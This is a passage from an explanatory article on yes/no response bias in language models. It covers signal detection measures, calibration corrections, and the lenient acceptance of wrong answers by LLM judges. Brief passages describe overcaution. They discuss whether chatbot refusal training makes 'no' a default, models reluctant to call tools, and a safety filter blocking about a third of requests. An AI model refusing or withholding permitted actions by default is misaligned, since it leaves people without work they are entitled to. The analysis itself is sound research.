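Song and colleagues first tested what each model knew by asking it to answer without any supporting text and allowing it to say that it didn't know. They then sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or couldn't answer. The no-bias was strongest on the questions it couldn't answer, where the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. In the statement form, the models didn't lean consistently in either direction on these questions.

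As further evidence, the table shows the share of yes and no answers that changed to "Unanswerable" when that option was added, on questions where the model lacked the knowledge. One end of each range comes from positive cases and the other from negative cases.

| Model | Yes answers withdrawn | No answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43–67% | 78–79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30–46% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 14–16% | 37–41% |
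| GPT-4o | 34–44% | 55–62% |

The researchers chose questions that the models had already failed to answer, so high withdrawal rates are unsurprising. It is more informative that every model withdrew its "no" answers more often than its "yes" answers, as we would expect if the models had often said "no" when they didn't know.

The extra option also led Qwen to withdraw 60% of its correct no answers, but only 9% of its correct yes answers, on questions it could answer. Supplying a text that contained the answer also reduced the no-bias, though some remained on questions the model could not answer or answered incorrectly without the text.

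Saying no by default can be reasonable. For a question like "Who wrote this book?", most possible names are wrong, so a model that knows nothing about the book has reason to reject any given name. But on a balanced set, half of the proposed answers are right, so the same habit lowers recall.

The word a model must answer with also affects which way it leans. Song's team tried a third format, in which the model chose between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". For every model except Mistral, this usually reduced the lean towards no and raised the overall score, even though the question and the two possible verdicts were the same. Sonnet 4.5 changed in a similar way when it answered with letters.

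### Yes/no answers against graded ones

Asking for a rating instead of a yes or no is another way to check whether the format changes the judgment. In the first of two experiments in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) gave five models 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The models answered as particular survey respondents, whose age, education, politics and other details were in the prompt.

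When the models rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings fell on the supporting side, but they supported only 60.7% of the statements when they had to answer yes or no. The words "yes" and "no" can't account for the whole drop, because support also fell when the models answered with 1 or 0 instead, to 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. In Braun's English results, answers also shifted away from the option named in the question, whether that meant saying yes or no.

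This comparison depends on counting any rating above 5 as support. A model that gives ratings above 5 too readily would produce the same drop even if its yes/no answers were unbiased. Value statements have no correct answers, so they can't be used to check whether the bias is in the ratings or the yes/no answers.

The second experiment had a better reference point, since people had rated the tone of its 213 news headlines. The models' graded ratings showed no consistent bias against the human ones. When Lu and colleagues asked for a choice between two categories, the results depended on the question:

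| How the model answered | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L for positive and negative | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

In the last row, a headline counts as positive if the model said no. The last two rows form a flip pair, so Huang's formula gives b = 0.232 − 0.593, or −0.36. Across both questions, the models said yes only 32% of the time. Averaging the two rows gives 41% positive, close to the graded result. This suggests that the models leaned towards the word "no" rather than towards negative judgments.

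Lu and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they treat the K and L answers as unbiased. Compared with those answers, the models lean towards negative judgments, and also towards the word "no" when asked whether a headline is negative. The letters may not be neutral, though, since Sonnet prefers B to A. Part of the −0.36 may also not be bias, because "no" is a natural answer to both questions when a headline is neutral, even though the instructions told the models to treat "no" as the opposite category.

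### Weighing the possible causes

Language models learn to predict text, so one possible cause is how often "yes" and "no" appear in their training data, especially after questions. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which word frequency, word choice and word order distorted models' attempts to imitate random events such as coin tosses. Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" also depended on the word, since it disappeared when the model used letters instead.

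Word frequency in training text doesn't easily explain, on its own, why models that presumably learned from similar text lean in opposite directions, as GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1 did on the same strings. It also doesn't explain why one model changes direction when the prompt changes. Huang, Song and Lu measured models' answers but didn't count words in training text, so their experiments leave this cause largely untested.

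The order of the options clearly affects the answer, and an experimenter can isolate this effect by reversing the order and changing nothing else. On the yes/no questions, the Claude models with a sizeable order effect favoured the last option and the two Gemini models favoured the first, but Huang found that the same model can switch its preference when the labels change. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to presentation, including a change of labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up. Order can't fully explain why models lean towards yes or no, though, since most of Sonnet 4.5's lean remained after Huang balanced the order.

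*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the best evidence about training, a comparison of three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One version had only learned to predict text, another had further training as a chatbot, and a third, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the strong no-bias. Cheung and colleagues conclude that chatbot training probably caused it. The difference between the versions is also evidence against word frequency as the whole explanation, because all three share the same initial training.

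It is less clear which part of the chatbot training was responsible. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Maximilian Maier, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect or avoid these biases. But a model trained to please might be expected to say yes. Chatbot training also teaches models to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and learning to decline could make "no" a safe answer in difficult moral cases. The comparison of the three versions can't separate these possibilities, and it covers only one family of models. Instruction training doesn't always produce a no-bias, since the original LLaVA was also trained to follow instructions and said yes to almost every question about objects in pictures.

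Missing knowledge explains when a model leans towards one answer better than it explains which answer it favours. Song's models mostly fell back on "no", but GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini fell back on "yes" when they struggled with long strings in the grammar test. Both patterns fit Huang's finding that a push towards one answer has the most effect when a model is undecided. They suggest that a model is more likely to give a default answer when it lacks knowledge, and that training and the prompt help determine that default.

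Evidence conflicts on whether more reasoning reduces a model's lean, as we would expect if the lean comes from answering without enough thought. Huang found that a reasoning budget moved Sonnet 4.5's total lean 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's total hardly changed with more reasoning, even though its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Song and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step usually increased the no-bias. Their models were older, and their score compares two formats, choosing between statements and answering yes or no. Reasoning consistently improved performance in the first format but helped little or even hurt in the second, so the difference between them grew.

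### The comparison with people

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements or answer yes whatever the content, a habit called acquiescence bias. In a survey of Honduran households that Lu and colleagues cite, people were 13% more likely to answer yes when given two options than when given a graded scale. Researchers often attribute the habit to a wish to give socially acceptable answers and to pressure to conform.

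The models in Lu's experiments moved in the opposite direction while following instructions to answer as a particular person would. If they had copied human survey habits from their training text, a yes/no format should have raised their support for the statements. The human tendency also varies with the setting, as the small difference between the two versions of the Reddit dilemmas shows.

The usual explanations for acquiescence also fit models poorly. A person may agree to avoid friction with an interviewer, but Huang's prompts expressed no opinion for a model to agree with. Training on people's ratings could reward agreeable answers in general, but that would not explain a model that answers no to both versions of a question, or one whose answers change when "no" comes before "yes". GPT-5.6-Luna comes closest to the human pattern, because it often affirmed both approval and opposition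 when it answered in letters. But it answered no about two-thirds of the time when Huang worded the questions in full and asked for a yes or no.

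## Separating what a model can tell apart from how readily it says yes

Models A and B both answer 75% of the questions correctly, but they may not be equally good at telling true claims from false ones. With the same ability, A might answer more questions correctly if it said yes less readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether they have noticed something faint, measures the ability to tell true from false separately from the readiness to say yes.

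### Evidence and a threshold

The theory assumes that each claim produces some amount of evidence for yes, and that the model answers yes whenever that amount exceeds a threshold. True claims produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold lets the model accept every true claim and reject every false one. Lowering the threshold makes the model accept more true claims and more false ones.

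In the standard version, the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for both groups. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means a bias towards answering yes.

Recall and the false-yes rate, which is the share of false claims accepted, are enough to calculate both numbers. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67, z(25%) is −0.67 and z(95%) is 1.64. The formulas, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give them, are

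d′ = z(recall) − z(false-yes rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-yes rate)].

To see why, suppose the threshold is t standard deviations above the average false claim. Then z(false-yes rate) is −t and z(recall) is d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′. Multiplying their sum by −1/2 gives t − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint to the threshold.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
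| z(recall) | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| z(false-yes rate) | −0.13 | −0.67 |
| d′ | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| c | −0.76 | 0 |
| Expected accuracy with c = 0 | 81% | 75% |

With the threshold at the midpoint, recall and specificity both equal the share of the bell curve below d′/2, which is about 81% for A. If A were strict enough to accept only 25% of false claims, as B does, it would still accept 86% of true ones, compared with B's 75%. If B were as lenient as A, it would accept 92% of true claims and 53% of false ones, and its accuracy would fall to about 70%.

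On these assumptions, A separates true claims from false ones better than B does, even though it accepts more false claims. That doesn't justify using A as it stands, but a stricter threshold would improve A, whereas B's threshold is already the best one for a balanced set.

The same calculation gives similar d′ values for Jev and GPT-6 Astra, the two claim checkers with almost equal balanced accuracy: about 1.65 for Jev and 1.69 for Astra. Their c values differ more, at −0.09 for Jev and +0.23 for Astra. Astra accepted fewer unsupported claims mainly because it had a higher threshold for saying yes.

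The formulas don't work at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. A common correction adds half a yes answer to each group and one question to each group's total. With this correction, MultiModal-GPT, which answered yes to all 3,000 POPE questions, gets a d′ of 0 and a c of about −3.4.

### If the bell curves are wrong

The students who copied half of their exam answers and guessed the rest had the same scores as A and B, but they all knew the same amount. For each question, a student either had the answer or didn't, with nothing in between. If A and B work the same way, Youden's J is the right measure of ability, A and B tie, and removing A's lean would leave it at 75%. We can't tell from one pair of recall and specificity figures whether a model is more like the students or the bell curves.

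The two curves may also differ in spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions. The study compared correct and incorrect answers, and its measure of evidence was the average log probability of the words in a model's own answer. The slope of a standard plot estimates the spread for incorrect answers divided by the spread for correct ones. It ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85 across all 42 conditions, indicating that the evidence for correct answers was more spread out. Fitting the curves directly gave a ratio of 1.17 for a model whose slope was 0.78, so the evidence probably isn't quite normally distributed either.

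With a spread ratio of s, the usual replacement for d′ is

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(recall) − s × z(false-yes rate)].

Cacioli's paper applies s to the recall term instead, which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio. Model A's estimated best possible accuracy on a balanced set depends considerably on the assumed spread. It is about 87% if s is 0.6, but about 77% if the false claims are the more spread-out group, in the same proportion. A has a higher d_a than B as long as both models have the same s and that value is below about 1.77. Cacioli's slopes are far below 1.77, though they come from a different task.

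In the dispute over grammar, a prediction from d′ failed. Text-davinci-003's original answers give a d′ of 0.64, which implies 63% accuracy at a neutral threshold, but its accuracy stayed near chance when new instructions removed its bias. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because new instructions can change more than the threshold, but it suggests that Model A may also fall short of its predicted 81%.

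### Scoring the ranking of claims

An evaluator who can measure the evidence directly doesn't have to assume how it is distributed. For a language model, the log probability of the "yes" token minus that of the "no" token can serve as the evidence for a claim. The model normally says yes when this margin is above zero. The evaluator can also try every other cut-off and plot recall against the false-yes rate at each one, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

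The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs of one true and one false claim in which the true claim has the higher margin. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose three true claims have margins of 3.1, 2.4 and 1.0, and three false ones have 1.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The model answers yes to all six, so its accuracy is 50%. But the true claim has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A cut-off of 2 would classify five of the six claims correctly.

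For normal curves of equal spread, the AUC is the share of the standard normal curve below d′/√2, which would be 0.89 for Model A and 0.83 for Model B. The evaluator needs the margins to measure it. Yes/no answers alone give only one point on the ROC curve, and the area under the two straight lines joining that point to the ends of the curve equals balanced accuracy, which is 75% for both models.

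Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report a real case much like the six claims. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions followed from the premises, and the rest had one change in meaning that made them invalid. The model said yes every time. Its margins were all positive and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, yet their AUC was 0.887.

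Under the equal-spread theory, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71 and an expected accuracy of 80% at a neutral threshold. Villuri and colleagues chose a threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures in their problems, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%, close to the predicted 80%.

They also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero in either direction, while the AUC changed much less. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved Qwen3-0.6B's average margin from 4.6 standard deviations to almost exactly zero and raised its accuracy to 81.4%, about as much as choosing a cut-off did. The ranking of the problems by margin stayed much the same, with a rank correlation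 of 0.79, so the examples worked mostly by moving the threshold.

### Correcting with an empty question

Several methods estimate a model's lean toward one answer from its token probabilities and subtract it. Many derive from contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) devised for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They replaced the text to be judged with a placeholder such as "N/A", which should favour neither answer. In a prompt about whether reviews were positive, GPT-3 gave the placeholder a 61.8% chance of being positive.

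The method divides each answer's probability by the probability of the same answer for the placeholder. A review with a probability p of being positive then counts as positive only if p/0.618 is greater than (1 − p)/0.382, which happens when p is above 61.8%, the placeholder's probability of being positive. With another prompt for the same task, Zhao and colleagues found the best threshold was 68%, which gave 94% accuracy. Across their tasks, contextual calibration raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 points.

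Contextual calibration can mislead because "N/A" may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that in a task about whether one sentence supports another, both sentences become "N/A", and a model may treat identical text as support. The estimate then includes a lean towards yes that real questions don't produce. On the logic problems, Villuri and colleagues got 55.9% accuracy with contextual calibration, compared with 81.0% with the fitted cut-off. The estimated correction also changed by two standard deviations from one placeholder to another.

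In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) compared real questions with an input that had even less content. They tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two balanced question sets. The first set asks about general properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, and the second gives a sentence of context before each question. Their bias score is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers, which on a balanced set equals recall minus specificity.

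With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards yes on the first set, but three leaned towards no on the second. On average, instruction-tuned models leaned less than the base versions. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern in the moral dilemmas.

For their "generic" correction, Bhatt and Ivanova measure the probabilities of yes and no when the prompt contains only a start marker, and subtract them from the probabilities for each question. For the "specific" correction, they use the average probabilities on 80% of the questions to correct the other 20%, and rotate until every question has been corrected.

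| Set and prompt | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties, no examples | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Context, no examples | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| Properties, with examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| Context, with examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

All the changes are relative to the uncorrected average, so a change of −100% removes the bias, and one of −151% would turn a bias score of 0.20 into −0.10. The generic correction overshot in three of the four cases and lowered accuracy in all three. A model's preference without a question is evidently a poor guide to its preference with one. The specific correction nearly removed the bias in every case and raised accuracy by 1% to 7%.

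### The sign of the correction

Anyone who wants to use the specific correction should check the direction of the subtraction, because the 2025 paper describes it the wrong way round. The correction term is half the difference between the average log probabilities of yes and no:

c_corr = ½ [mean log p(yes) − mean log p(no)].

This term is positive when the model leans towards yes. The paper's text adds it to yes and subtracts it from no, which would double the average lean. Suppose the averages are −0.4 for yes and −1.4 for no, so the term is 0.5. A question with −0.6 for yes and −1.2 for no has a margin of 0.6, below the average of 1.0, so the corrected answer should be no. Subtracting 0.5 from yes and adding it to no gives −1.1 and −0.7, which is a no. Following the paper's text gives −0.1 and −1.7, a larger margin for yes than before the correction.

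The bias disappears in the reported results, so the error is probably only in the description. In the follow-up *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) explicitly say that they subtract each answer's average.

### How much accuracy a correction recovers

The follow-up covers 12 newer open-weight models and needs only 100 sample questions, half of them with the answer yes. Larger samples helped very little. On bAbI, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B started at 59.0% accuracy with an absolute half-gap of 0.41. That is the largest lean possible at that accuracy, so the model must have answered every question of one kind (yes or no) correctly and only 18% of the other kind. Subtracting the averages raised its accuracy to 87.9%, compared with 70.8% for contextual calibration.

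These results can also test the equal-spread formula. The accuracy and the size of the lean before correction give d′, which predicts the accuracy at a neutral threshold.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy before | Gap between recall and specificity | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, base | 74.2% | 41 points | 80% | 86.6% |
| Properties, base | 79.0% | 37 points | 87% | 87.0% |
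| Context, base | 65.9% | 61 points | 76% | 72.5% |
| Arithmetic, instruct | 78.8% | 32 points | 83% | 84.6% |
| bAbI, instruct | 86.6% | 26 points | 95% | 88.7% |
| Context, instruct | 75.0% | 24 points | 77% | 75.5% |
| Properties, instruct | 86.3% | 7 points | 87% | 86.3% |

The first row's figures nearly match Model A's, and the correction gained about twice as much as the formula predicted. In the bAbI row, it gained only a quarter of the predicted amount. Subtracting an average doesn't always give the best cut-off. That could explain some of the gains that fell below the prediction, but not a gain above it. The formula is good enough to show that a large lean may be hiding ability, but its estimate of how much can be off by six or seven points.

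A correction also has to come from the same conditions in which it will be used. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one model, question set or prompt to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between question sets and 10% of transfers between models or between prompts succeeded. Using a correction from another model in the same family made the bias slightly worse on average.

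### Knowing which way to move

Two models with similar accuracy may need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues give the example of When2Call, a test of whether a model should use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 65% and 64%, but Gemma seldom called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

To compare models' thresholds for saying yes, Dong's team built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions. A typical question asks whether using a humidifier is wise in a room that is very dry, or in one that is dangerously wet. A rule computes the evidence for yes from how much closer the tool brings the room to normal, so every model is measured on the same scale with the same zero. Of the 21 models whose thresholds the team could estimate well, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical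 in size, differed in direction, with one saying yes too often and the other too rarely.

Some of this reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". When the team reversed the questions so that "no" meant using the tool, they found that this preference accounted for nearly all of the reluctance in four of 16 models. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after the team separated out this preference. A model's threshold on these questions didn't predict its threshold on When2Call (correlation −0.01).

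The team then moved the thresholds directly by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it answered. On When2Call, this raised the share of examples where Mistral-Small-24B called the tool from 37% to 55% and moved its c from +0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by about three points, so a c closer to zero does not guarantee more correct answers.

Altering the activations of five models to push them towards action on five tests lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations, often because the model was already too ready to act. When 50 labelled examples from each test were used to choose the direction and strength of the push, only one combination got worse. Where the test had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as the push in 19 of 20 cases, so an evaluator with access to token probabilities rarely needs to alter activations.

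### Evidence that points the wrong way

Moving a threshold doesn't change how a model ranks claims, so it can't fix a reversed ranking, where false claims score above true ones. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found reversed rankings when asking models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In a pilot with four commercial models and several prompts, no model labelled more than 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI with any prompt, so their answers made all four look similarly unable to detect AI text.

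When a developer doesn't release token probabilities, a model's confidence ratings can be used instead. Here, the ratings distinguished two kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold for answering "AI" would have caught many more of the AI messages. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34. It tended to suspect the human messages more than the AI ones, and no choice of threshold can correct that.

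Reversing the answers of such a model is not a reliable fix, because they can be inverted on one kind of text and not on another. After Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages.

Instructions can also reverse a ranking. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the AUC was 0.03, so the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters.

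Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, try to recover the judgment in such cases from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it produces its next word. They use labelled examples to find the direction in which the states for correct and incorrect answers differ. Projecting a new state onto that direction gives a score for the judgment. The score works well for "Is the proposed answer correct?" but poorly for "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", because the state also reflects how the model has to express its verdict.

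To remove that part, Jang and colleagues give the model the same item under two instructions and subtract one hidden state from the other, so the difference comes from the instruction. Over many items, these differences lie mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, and they delete those directions from the score. The table gives the AUC on negated questions.

| Judgment | Original score | After removing the instruction's part |
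|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Is the response safe? | 0.480 | 0.891 |

For correctness, the model's own answers to the negated question had an AUC of 0.665, so they too missed much of what the model could tell apart. The "label-free" in the title applies only to finding the directions to delete. The score still needs labelled examples, or the model's own yes/no answers as a substitute. The method also needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell models usually keep private. Jang's team tested the method only on binary judgments, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

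### What a correction needs

An evaluator who has only the yes and no answers can estimate d′ and c but can't correct individual answers, because nothing shows which yeses were close calls. Changing yeses to noes at random removes the yes-bias, but it also makes some correct answers wrong. To bring Model A's yes-rate to 50%, the evaluator would have to change 29% of its yes answers, which would leave both recall and specificity at 68%.

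Cacioli prompted models to answer more liberally or more conservatively and found no graded shift in the threshold. The conservative instruction made two models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and lowered their sensitivity. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't change the threshold (c) alone in Cacioli's tests. It also changed the AUC, and accuracy fell.

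An evaluator who has token probabilities but no labels can set the threshold at the median margin, so that the model says yes to half of the questions. On Villuri's logic problems, this did as well as the fitted cut-off (81.0%), but only because half of the conclusions were valid. When only 10% of the claims are true, Model A already says yes to half of them, so the median rule would leave its answers unchanged.

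If the evaluator knows the share of true claims, π, the equal-spread theory gives the threshold with the highest expected accuracy:

c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′.

The threshold that maximizes accuracy is 0 on a balanced set. With 10% true claims, it is 1.24 for Model A, which would accept 36% of the true claims and fewer than 2% of the false ones. Accuracy would rise from 59% to 92%, only two points better than rejecting everything. If missing a true claim is worse than accepting a false one, the best threshold is lower.

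Telling a model the share doesn't reliably make it adjust correctly. When the stated share changes, the model's log-odds should shift by as much as the log-odds of the share. Laubrock found that base models shifted less than this, and most models with further training shifted more.

Correcting a model's bias can't improve its accuracy much when d′ is near zero. Fine-tuning replaced Mistral-7B's bias toward "no" on arithmetic with a bias toward "yes", but accuracy hardly improved because d′ was below 0.1 both before and after. On MuSiQue, the same model's d′ was already about 1.1 before tuning, which implies 71% accuracy at a neutral threshold. Tuning raised its accuracy to that level with almost no change in d′.

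Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B yes/no questions about where an ant would be after four to six moves on a grid. The model again answered yes every time, but here they found little evidence that it could tell true claims from false ones. The AUC of its margins was 0.54, and a classifier trained on its hidden states reached 0.58.

Training on correct answers can raise d′ itself. On the half of the FLIPACT questions that Dong's team kept out of training, moving the threshold improved four models' accuracy by one to five points, while training on the computed answers improved it by 17 to 24 points. The gain from training didn't carry over to other tests.

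## Models that grade other models: accepting wrong answers

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to mark another model's answers as acceptable or not. The judge's recall is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. A judge with low specificity inflates the scores of weak models and makes them hard to tell from strong ones.

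### High agreement, low specificity

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, write comments telling high-school students what to fix in 366 faulty Python programs. The same models then judged each comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

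Overall accuracy hides this weakness because few of the comments were invalid. The six labelled sets contain 5,520 valid comments and 453 invalid ones, or 7.6%. On this mix, a judge with a recall of 96% and a specificity of 25% would agree with the experts 90.6% of the time and have an F1 of 95.0%. A program that marked every comment valid would score higher on both measures, at 92.4% and 96.1%.

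Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest recall (83.8%). Its accuracy on the same mix would be only about 82%. But its J of 0.37 shows that it told valid comments from invalid ones better than the typical judge, whose specificity of under 25% keeps J below 0.25. Jain's team nonetheless presents it as a strong writer of feedback that struggles as a judge.

An older study, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), found leniency in a much easier task, comparing short quiz answers with reference answers, on which people almost always agreed. Some judges that matched the human verdict on more than 90% of answers still gave scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. The paper models each judge much like the exam students who copied some answers and guessed the rest. The judge gets a certain share of the verdicts right, which equals J, and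 passes some fraction of the remaining answers regardless of quality. For Llama-2-70B, the estimated share was 0.66 and the estimated fraction was 0.99, which imply a recall of nearly 100% and a specificity of 66%. JudgeLM-7B was more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, with an implied recall of 74% and specificity of 94%.

Specificity also depended on what was wrong with the answer. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs without their numbers.

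*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four judge models could tell whether chatbot responses respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With a prompt that named some of the relevant principles, GPT-4o-mini had a weighted F1 of 0.89 and Fanar, a Qatari model, had 0.82. These scores are close even though GPT-4o-mini caught 90% of the unacceptable responses and Fanar caught 26%, because weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size, and most of the responses were acceptable. Fanar's safety filter also blocked about a third of the requests, disproportionately those about unacceptable responses.

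### Majority votes and vetoes

Combining several judges helps less if they all lean the same way. Jain's team first counted a comment as valid if at least 8 of the 14 judges passed it. The estimated share of valid comments was then wrong by up to 14.8 points across the six labelled models. Much of this error arose because judges returned verdicts in the wrong format, which left 9.7% of the votes blank, and a blank vote couldn't count towards the eight needed. Repairing most of the blank votes reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. That is only slightly better than guessing 92% for every model, which would have been wrong by at most 5.5 points because the true shares ranged only from 86.5% to 95.4%.

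The team then tried a veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points after the repairs. The team used the human labels to set the threshold of four, so the method needs some labelled data.

The veto's estimates were good even though it accepted most of the invalid comments. Its specificity was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and its recall was 95.5%. When 92.4% of comments are valid, the veto wrongly rejects 4.2% of all comments and wrongly accepts 5.2%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If only 60% of a model's comments were valid, the veto would estimate that 85% were. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could have caught them.

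### How a judge shrinks differences between models

Suppose a share x of a model's answers is good. A judge with recall r and specificity s passes a share r of the good answers and a share 1 − s of the bad ones, so

measured pass rate = r·x + (1 − s)(1 − x) = (1 − s) + (r + s − 1)·x.

The number multiplying x is J. For a judge with a recall of 96% and a specificity of 25%, J is 0.21, which gives these results:

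| True share of good answers | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 20% | 79.2% |
| 40% | 83.4% |
| 60% | 87.6% |
| 80% | 91.8% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

If a grader accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, a model that gets everything wrong still scores 75%. Improving a model's true accuracy from 60% to 80% raises its score by only 4.2 points, because the 20-point gain is multiplied by 0.21, the difference between the two acceptance rates. Detecting that improvement as reliably as with human labels would take about ten times as many answers.

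The judge overestimates models below 94.9% and underestimates those above it. Jain's six labelled models were fairly close to 94.9%, so judges that missed most invalid comments could still give plausible overall scores.

As long as J is positive and the judge treats every model alike, the distortion preserves the models' order, apart from sampling error. This fits a result from Thakur and colleagues. Mistral 7B and a simple search for the reference answer in the text both agreed only moderately with people about individual answers, but they ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

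The ranking of models can change if the judge accepts wrong answers from some models more often than from others. Suppose two models both give 70% good answers, and the judge passes 96% of the good answers from each. If its specificity is 25% for one model's answers and 45% for the other's, their measured pass rates are 89.7% and 83.7%. This false difference of six points is larger than the 4.2 points that a real improvement of 20 points would add to the pass rate at 25% specificity.

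### Correcting the measured pass rate

Solving the formula for x gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

x = (measured pass rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

A measured rate of 87.6% gives (0.876 − 0.75)/0.21, or 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to judges and work out how uncertain the result is. The evaluator first estimates r and s from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

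[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)²·s(1 − s)/m₀ + x²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the measured pass rate, n is the number of answers the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration sample. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. Lee's version also makes small adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small.

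Because the formula divides by J², correcting for a weak judge makes the estimate much more uncertain. The table applies the formula, without the small adjustments, to a model that gives good answers 60% of the time. The judge marks 1,000 answers, and the calibration sample has 100 good and 100 bad ones.

| Method | J | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with r = 96%, s = 25% | 0.21 | ±22 points |
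| Judge with r = 90%, s = 70% | 0.60 | ±10 points |
| Judge with r = 95%, s = 95% | 0.90 | ±5 points |
| People label 200 of the model's answers | none | ±7 points |

With the first judge, a small calibration error has a large effect. If the judge's specificity were estimated at 30% instead of 25%, the corrected rate would be 68% instead of 60%, and an estimate of 20% would give 48%. Errors of this size are common with only 100 bad answers. If J were 0.05, the same error could make the denominator zero. When J is zero, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so no correction can recover x.

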